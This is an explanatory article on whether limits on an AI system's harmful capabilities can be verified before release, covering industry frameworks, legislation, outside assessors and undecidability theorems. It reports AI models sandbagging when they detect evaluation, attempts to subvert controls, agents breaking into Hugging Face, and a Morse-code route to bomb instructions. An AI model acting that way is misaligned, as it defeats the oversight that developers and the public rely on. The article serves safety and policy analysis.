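# Verifying limits on an AI system's capacity to cause harm before it is released

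## What does it mean to limit an AI's capacity to do harm, and to verify the limit?

A capability limit is a constraint meant to make a harmful act impossible, or much harder, for an AI system, regardless of the system's goals or its users' intentions. The more familiar safeguard, training a system to refuse dangerous requests, leaves the underlying ability in place. Proposals for capability limits range from removing dangerous material from a model's training data to international caps on computing power. Nearly all of them depend on someone being able to verify, before the system is released, that the limit holds, and researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

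The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, records that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. Tests before release had failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 several developers could no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk. Failing to rule out an ability does not show that a model has it, but verifying a limit inside the model requires showing that the ability is absent.

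### How a model gets its abilities

A programmer who writes ordinary software adds each function deliberately and can list them all afterwards. Developers of large AI models instead build a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength (the weights), feed it large amounts of text and other data, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly whenever the network's output is wrong. A model may learn some virology this way without anyone writing it in, because virology was in the data and learning it reduced the errors.

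Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe how developers build an AI system in stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training, the first round of learning, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers adapt that model by training it further on examples from a chosen field, or by rewarding outputs they like and penalising those they don't, testing as they go. They then build it into a system with a chat window, web access, filters on inputs and outputs, and software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks.

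A model is released when people outside the developer can first use it. The developer's own staff may already have been running it for some time, which is called internal use. Some developers let outsiders use a model only through the developer's servers. Others publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

Developers have to look for a model's abilities after training, and they can miss some. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, gives the example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code. Its developer learned of this only after release. A finding about the base model may also be out of date by the time the product ships, because a growing share of recent improvement has come from post-training and from letting models compute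 for longer when they answer.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

If a person with no laboratory training asks a model for help making a dangerous pathogen, harm depends on whether the model could give help that works, whether it would give that help, and whether anyone or anything could act on the answer.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, define a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, with enough resources and the best possible elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through clever prompting, added tools or further training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under either definition, a refusal is weak evidence that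 a model lacks a capability, because the model may decline a question about pathogens a hundred times and still be able to answer it. A reliable success demonstrates the capability, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. A capability is harmful if it would let the system, or someone using the system, cause serious harm, even if the capability is never used.

Propensity is how likely a system is to use an ability it has. Stix and colleagues use the term for what a system tends to do under real conditions, with ordinary prompts and its safety mechanisms running. Researchers can measure propensity separately from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports new tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion, and finds that systems with similar capability profiles but different tendencies performed differently in predictable ways. In the pathogen case,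 the relevant propensity is how readily the model complies.

Opportunity is everything outside the model that allows its output to have an effect in the world. Stix and colleagues split it into affordances (the resources and openings a system has for affecting the world) and permissions (its authorisation to use them). A model that only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one with tools, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out, though its influence may still be large if people act on what it writes. Taking away the model's internet connection would hamper a system acting by itself far more than it would hamper the would-be poisoner, who carries out the physical steps himself.

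Limits on capability appeal to people who worry about both AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and misuse, because such limits don't rely on the good conduct of the model or the user. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, accepts that the ability to do harm is itself a risk, but argues that the risk is of a different order because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is a fair point about scheming but not about misuse, since a fully compliant model would try to help a user who asked for a pathogen.

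### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, dividing the ways of keeping a very capable AI safe into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* describes as "influencing what the AI wants to do". In the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg examined one restricted design, an "oracle" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this presented considerable challenges.

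*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists Bostrom's main methods of capability control:

- boxing, which cuts the system's contact with the outside world to a minimum;
- incentives, which arrange the environment so that cooperating pays;
- stunting, which restricts the system's faculties or its information;
- tripwires, which trigger a shutdown when a test detects some boundary being crossed.

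Incentives do not fit well in that list because they are not capability limits in the strict sense. They leave the ability to do harm intact and change only whether using it is worthwhile.

Several of Bostrom's doubts about his own methods have lasted. John Danaher's commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains Bostrom's concern that a system stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little overcomes the handicap. Restricting a system's data might not help either, because one that had seen only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about other subjects. One kind of tripwire would regularly test the system's abilities and shut it down if they came close to a set level. This is very nearly what developers now call a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which stronger safeguards or a halt become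 mandatory. Bostrom also expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting their work.

He was writing about a hypothetical superintelligence with plans of its own. The distinction between "cannot" and "will not" applies equally to the pathogen case, which requires only a knowledgeable model and a malicious customer.

### Where a limit can sit

The most direct place to limit harm is the model itself. A developer can remove dangerous virology from the training data (data filtering) or try to alter a trained model so that it no longer has the knowledge (unlearning). If either method works, the model cannot give useful help with the pathogen, no matter who runs it.

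A limit can also sit in the model's surroundings. Here the model may know the virology perfectly well, but a filter blocks the answer, or the system has no means of ordering materials, or a monitor cuts the session off. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, draw the line between these two locations in their account of the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even with the model on unmonitored servers and with plenty of computing power. A control argument has to hold only while the control measures are in place. Somebody who steals the weights leaves the filter behind. (Their further category of trustworthiness arguments, on which a system could do great harm but reliably behaves well, concerns propensity and involves no capability limit at all.)

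A limit can also apply earlier, to the resources that go into making a model. The most obvious is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run it. A cap on training compute rests on the expectation that models below a certain size will be less capable in general, not just less capable with pathogens. It is also practical, because a hundred thousand chips are hard to hide.

Finally, a developer may need permission to proceed. A regulator, a treaty or a company's own policy can forbid training or release until the developer has met some condition, such as providing evidence that the model gives novices no real help with biological weapons. This requirement limits the developer's conduct directly and the model's abilities only indirectly, so how well it works depends on what evidence the rule requires and whether the authority can enforce a refusal.

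### Proof, testing and checking the process

Verifying a limit means gaining justified confidence that it holds. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues define verification, in the engineering sense, as providing justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. They separate it from validation, which checks whether the specification is the right one. For pathogens, the specification itself is hard to write. Song and colleagues observe that some laboratory protocols serve harmless and harmful experiments equally well, and a user can break some harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent. Nobody can run "cannot help make a pathogen" as a test, or give it to a proof checker, as it stands.

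A verifier can use formal proof, testing, or checks on the development process. A formal proof is a machine-checkable mathematical demonstration that a system meets a precise specification. It covers every case the specification includes, but no others. In testing, verifiers run the system on chosen tasks, elicit as much capability as they can, and infer how it would perform on other tasks. Checking the process means examining how the developer made the system, including which documents went into the training data, how much compute the training run used, and who altered the weights afterwards. An inspector can do this without querying the model, but then has to infer what the model can do from what went into it.

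The usual standard for verification is something less than certainty. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a safety case should put the probability of catastrophe during a deployment below an acceptable threshold, and offer 0.1% as an example. Any check that falls short of certainty can pass a system that has the harmful capability or flag one that lacks it.

Some made-up numbers show how these errors interact. Suppose that 10 models in every 1,000 could help a novice make a pathogen, and that a test misses one in ten of those and wrongly flags one in twenty of the rest. The test catches 9 dangerous models, misses 1, and flags about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly 50 of its 59 alarms are false. A model that passes has about a 1 in 940 chance of being dangerous, down from 1 in 100 before the test. The testers could miss fewer dangerous models by flagging more readily, but they would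 also raise more false alarms. This calculation depends on the miss rate, which testers cannot work out from their results unless they already know by some other means which models have the ability.

Whether 1 in 940 is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. After a false pass, a company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, perhaps before it does much damage. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model, because others already have copies, and the worst result could be an epidemic. A false alarm does less harm per case but happens more often. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, patients and researchers lose whatever good the model would have done, and a less careful competitor may take its place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if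 they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### The objection, in five parts

Critics of capability limits object that nobody can verify them. This objection combines several claims that need different evidence and would undermine different kinds of verification.

1. No general procedure can decide whether a system is harmless. This is a mathematical claim about any single method that would take an arbitrary program and always return the right answer, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has built a broad thesis of unverifiability around claims of this type. It bears most directly on proof.

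2. Tests cannot cover all uses. A general-purpose model accepts an unlimited variety of requests, and users will combine it with software its testers never thought of. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

3. A capable system may hide what it can do. The worry here is that testers ask the right question and get a misleading answer. Some models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise when they are being tested, and a model that recognised a test might engage in sandbagging, performing below its real ability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in which the evaluator, Apollo Research, saw so much evaluation awareness that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

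4. A limit may not survive later modification. Someone can retrain a model after it has passed, give it new tools, or strip out its safeguards, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call relatively easy to do once the weights are public. On this view even a perfectly accurate verdict describes only the version that the testers examined.

5. Outsiders cannot check a developer or a rival state. This could be true even if developers could verify their own systems without difficulty. A company has trade secrets to protect and may be using its strongest model internally, out of anyone's sight. Song and colleagues want auditing arrangements in which the auditor never gets direct access to the model's weights and the developer never learns exactly which tests the auditor ran, and they count the engineering of such arrangements among the open problems. Between states the difficulty is sharper,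 since a government that agreed to cap its own training runs would want to know that its rival had done the same, and neither would willingly open its data centres to the other.

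## Which limits have been proposed, and who must show that they hold?

The largest AI developers work mostly under limits they wrote themselves. A few governments have passed laws, which mainly require companies to publish their safety policies and follow them. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had also drafted bills that would let a regulator block a model. In the pathogen case, someone must show either that the model could not give a novice useful help or that safeguards would block that help. Under most current arrangements, the company that wants to sell the model both produces this evidence and decides whether it is good enough.

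### If-then commitments

Most company policies follow a pattern called the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives an example close to the pathogen case. Its "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

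This allows a company to build and sell a model with a harmful capability, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens, as long as the protections work. The developer has to show that a model below the tripwire lacks the capability. If the model is above the tripwire, the developer has to show that the protections hold, usually by having a red team try and fail to break them.

The primer describes several kinds of evidence for the first of these. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A more practical version substitutes a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with. In another, a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, which shows at which steps advice helps most but gives no direct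 evidence about any actual model. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler sets of chemistry and biology questions that were easier than the real task. A model that did badly on these was unlikely to be much use as an adviser on weapons.

A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, provided the testers tried hard to elicit its best work, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has the ability, because answering questions is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. Once models do well on the easy tests, a developer has to run the expensive ones or concede that it cannot rule the ability out, as several did in 2025. Karnofsky's primer also proposes a buffer, so that the protections become mandatory when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

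OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches "High". A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

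The upper threshold was a factor in OpenAI's decision to pause some training in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for the outputs its developer wants) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed. But OpenAI paused on evidence that a model might have the ability, without waiting for a definite finding.

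### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy defined a series of capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. A footnote let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protections. The promise was therefore always conditional, but many people took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

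The version that Anthropic released on 24 February 2026 has no pause commitment. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still commits unconditionally to keeping at least the filters, access controls and security measures it already has. More demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone.

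Anthropic has also changed what evidence it promises to provide. It had promised that, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but it no longer promises this. The threshold for automated research is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Once a model reaches that threshold, the policy recommends that developers in general provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

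Anthropic's main justification was that a company that slows down alone falls behind, and less careful developers then take the lead. Its other justification, which bears more directly on verification, was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause. Such an incentive is easier to act on when test results leave it unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic found its own did. The same problem arises whenever a developer tests its own model and stands to lose from a bad result.

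In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its released models, and any internal models it judges to pose significant extra risk, and give its reasons for going ahead. An independent party reviews a report only if the model passes a very high bar for capability and Anthropic considers the redactions significant. The change gives outsiders more information about Anthropic's models but fewer promises to measure the company against. Williams and Freund disliked it at first, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not have honoured. They noted, however, that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting.

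### Evidence before training continues

A company policy that applies only at release does not limit how the company uses its models internally. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring evidence earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models.) Full safety cases are an aspiration, and OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

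*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documentation must cover the training itself, the sealed environment in which the model runs, and the live monitoring of what it does. A different staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Once under way, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do and give auditors enough access to check the argument.

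Individual vetoes make it harder to overrule someone with doubts, and auditors can compare a written dissent with later events. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company described the guidelines as recommendations that it was still putting into practice. The documentation covers whether training has made the model misbehave and whether the company could contain and monitor it if so. It doesn't have to show that the model lacks a harmful capability, so a model could satisfy every requirement and still be able to provide instructions for making a pathogen.

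### Outside assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot.

Their assignments vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them or their successors. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings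 of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) likens this arrangement to contract work.

The terms limit what the assessors can tell the public. According to Apollo's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Without that disclosure, readers could not tell whether a gap in the report meant that Apollo had found nothing or could not publish what it found.

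Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two months earlier, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) had recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for escalating concerns. OpenAI's pilot offers fixed terms of weeks or months rather than continuous assessment. Mowshowitz still welcomed it, on the grounds that the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

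The pilot partly addresses the objection that outsiders cannot check a developer. Apollo and METR will see training records and unreleased model versions that no customer could examine. But they will use this access mainly to study propensity and monitoring, and the first phase will not establish whether any model lacks a particular harmful capability.

### A shared ceiling

In OpenAI's next proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for direct limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues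 that the same rules must apply to everyone, so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words in which the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word that actually came next,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

Lower perplexity means a model is better at predicting words. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words each time. If it gives them a probability of one in two, its perplexity is 2. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

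Perplexity takes little compute to measure and requires only the model's predictions. But the score depends on the text, so a shared threshold would require a common test passage that no developer had trained on. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models could score nearly the same on ordinary text even if only one had been trained on virology. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Perplexity does not measure this, so somebody would have to establish by other means the score at which monitoring begins to fail. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not propose a level for the first threshold, name anyone to check compliance, or suggest what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

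### Laws that require a published plan

Company frameworks have become the model for legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund add that it mandates quarterly reports on that risk. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, but the developer chooses them. A company that sets lax rules can therefore comply in full, though the state can penalise it for breaking them.

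New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law requires large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) presented a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices, still based on the Preparedness Framework, fit the new rules in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies OpenAI's risk process to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, and then only for risks that arise from circumventing oversight.

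Illinois has gone further on who does the checking. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit can establish that a company ran the tests it promised and recorded the results honestly, but it does not establish that a model lacks an ability unless the auditor also judges whether the tests were good enough.

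The European Union comes closer to asking for a demonstration. Its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set its own standard for how much systemic risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it judges that the model meets that standard. It must give the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying that judgment for the particular model, as well as a general plan.

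A coalition of American advocacy groups considers company-written standards the central weakness. In a letter to US Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and closer examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally.

### Bills that would require a demonstration

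*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, all of which were in Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR is the most explicit about the burden of proof, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

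Licensing changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under SB 53, a company that cannot tell whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen may release it if its own framework allows. Under a licensing system, the company would first have to persuade the regulator to allow the release. But the regulator would have no better tests than anyone else, and would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

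On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a further proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would also ban the most dangerous systems. Because the Act applies before use as well as before deployment, it would cover companies' internal use of a system before release, which rules about release do not.

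Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Such a ban needs a list of these traits because testing a finished superintelligence would be too late.

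Critics reply that the list covers AI that people already use, as Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). This objection is about where the line falls, so even excellent tests for every trait would not answer it. Legislators drawing the line face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers as testers do.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would not cover systems that merely share a general trait with superintelligence, but Congress would have to decide how much an AI can help build its successor before that counts as self-improvement. Anthropic has tried to quantify this with a threshold of two years' progress in one year, but a company can confirm such acceleration only after it has begun.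 In December, Sanders was still urging a pause and a ban.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Moment | Who must show it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Release at "High" and development at "Critical" without safeguards | Before release; during development | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Development and release without the protections for each capability level | Before the next level | Anthropic | Anthropic |
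| Anthropic's policy since then | Operating without a fixed minimum of protections; stronger ones are recommendations | Reports every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic | Anthropic; an outside reviewer in narrow cases |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Frontier reinforcement learning without safety documentation | Before a run starts or continues | The training team | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Nothing directly; they test claims about alignment and monitoring | Training and internal use | Four outside organisations, with access from OpenAI | Readers of the published findings; OpenAI keeps the decision |
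| OpenAI's shared thresholds | General capability relative to people | Before each threshold | Each developer | Not specified |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Operating without a published framework | Continuing duty | The developer | State authorities, on compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Operating without an annual audit | Yearly from 2028 | The developer | An independent auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Going ahead with a model whose risk the developer finds unacceptable | Development and market entry | The developer | The developer first, then the AI Office |
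| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release without approval | Before release | The developer | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (proposal) | Use or deployment without independent testing; the most dangerous systems altogether | Before internal use or release | Independent testers | Not specified in the institute's summary |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits | At any stage | Not settled by the ban itself | A new federal department |

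## Do mathematical results rule out verification?

Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that nobody can write a program for a task closely related to determining, without error, whether any given AI model can cause harm. Several papers have since concluded that powerful AI systems are unverifiable. The theorems behind this conclusion are sound, but most of them concern a single procedure that handles every possible program. A regulator deciding whether to license a model has to assess only that model, which its developer chose and could have built differently.

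### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will finish, but one that counts up from one and stops only at a negative number will run forever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle it, because a program that is still running after a year might stop a minute later.

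Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop on a given input, in every case. If such a program, H, existed, someone could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if H predicts stopping, and stops if H predicts running forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can give the right answer to every instance of it in a finite time.

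In 1953 H. G. Rice showed that undecidability extends far beyond halting. Under Rice's theorem, a property is undecidable if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and if some programs have it and others lack it. One example is "never outputs working instructions for a pathogen." The theorem does not cover "has at most 100 lines," which concerns how the program is written and can be checked by counting.

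### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to a superintelligent machine. They made the controller's task easier by assuming that someone had already defined harm perfectly in a programming language. The controller must still solve the "harming problem", which is to decide whether running a program R on an input D will harm people. A procedure Harm(R, D) that always decided this correctly would also solve the halting problem, as follows.

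1. Pick any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T stops on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then run HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm moves on to its second instruction and people get hurt. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far, and T can't hurt anyone by itself because it is sealed off.
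4. Harm therefore returns "harmful" for HaltHarm exactly when T stops on I. But Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

The same argument, with some other behaviour in place of HarmHumans, proves Rice's theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that strict containment, which would let a program run only if it is harmless, is impossible in principle. They apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language contains at least one harmful operation.

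HaltHarm is hard to check only because of T. The harmful routine is visible on the second line, so a cautious inspector would refuse to run the program without analyzing T. She would sometimes refuse a program that is harmless because its T never stops. The theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and never makes a mistake, but it allows one whose only mistakes are refusals of harmless programs.

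### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that people can't trust a proof more than they trust whoever or whatever checked it. If a program checked it, somebody has to check that program, then whatever they used to check it, and so on. The chain typically ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy adds that an AI can serve as a verifier, so the regress applies to AI too. He also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less able people are to predict, control or verify it.

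The regress rules out only certainty, as Yampolskiy acknowledges. More effort can keep raising confidence, and he expects probabilistic methods to supply "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one bad proof in a million. Every mathematical theorem, including Turing's, faces the same regress, and people still have justified confidence in theorems. The regress also doesn't support the trade-off between capability and control, because it is just as long for a pocket calculator as for a more capable system.

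### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more ambitious case in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. In his static result, which covers systems that stay the same, he argues that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI can be infallible, certify every safe system and run in a reasonable time all at once.

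Rice's theorem is an obstacle to verification when the range of inputs is unlimited, and so is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Restricting verification to finite machines doesn't avoid the problem, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine whether any given logical statement holds in every finite structure. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, since a finite grid of time steps and memory cells can record the whole run of a program that stops, but not of one that runs forever. It follows that no general algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could determine whether one fixed finite system is safe, though perhaps only with an impossible amount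 of computation.

His dynamic result is about systems that rewrite their own code. Let Φ be the rule by which a system modifies itself, so that program *x* becomes program Φ(*x*). The programs whose safety status survives one modification form the set

PRESERVE = { *x* : *x* is safe if and only if Φ(*x*) is safe }.

He assumes that the effect of Φ depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, so whether a program belongs to PRESERVE also depends only on what it does. As long as Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers remains unsafe under Φ, some programs are in the set and some are not. Rice's theorem then applies to PRESERVE, so no general procedure can determine in advance whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change.

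Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can keep a certificate permanently only if its behavior has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. He also argues that using a second AI as a supervisor would not help, because a supervisor weaker than the system has blind spots, and an equally expressive one needs its own supervisor.

The conclusion about permanent certificates does not follow from the theorem. Suppose, for example, that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 7, and that each self-modification adds 2 to every answer. A program that always answers 5 is safe now but unsafe after one change, so the theorem applies, and no procedure can predict the effect of the next change for every program. Yet a program that initially always answers 0 will answer 2 after one change, then 4, 6, 8 and so on. A one-line proof certifies it forever,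 however many times it changes, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number and 7 is odd. A system can therefore keep changing without losing its certificate if someone can prove that its changes preserve a property that guarantees safety. Gumbau Mezquita himself allows that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of modifications.

His argument also applies to the ordinary case of a model that its developers retrain or give new tools. Checking takes time, so a changed system that starts work at once runs for a while without a valid certificate. A rule that kept every changed system switched off until someone had rechecked it would prevent this, but it would delay the system's use.

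### One program is not every program

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agree with Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can predict the consequences of every piece of code. But they note that people routinely predict some consequences of a particular piece, and that programmers can write code in a way that makes it easier to verify.

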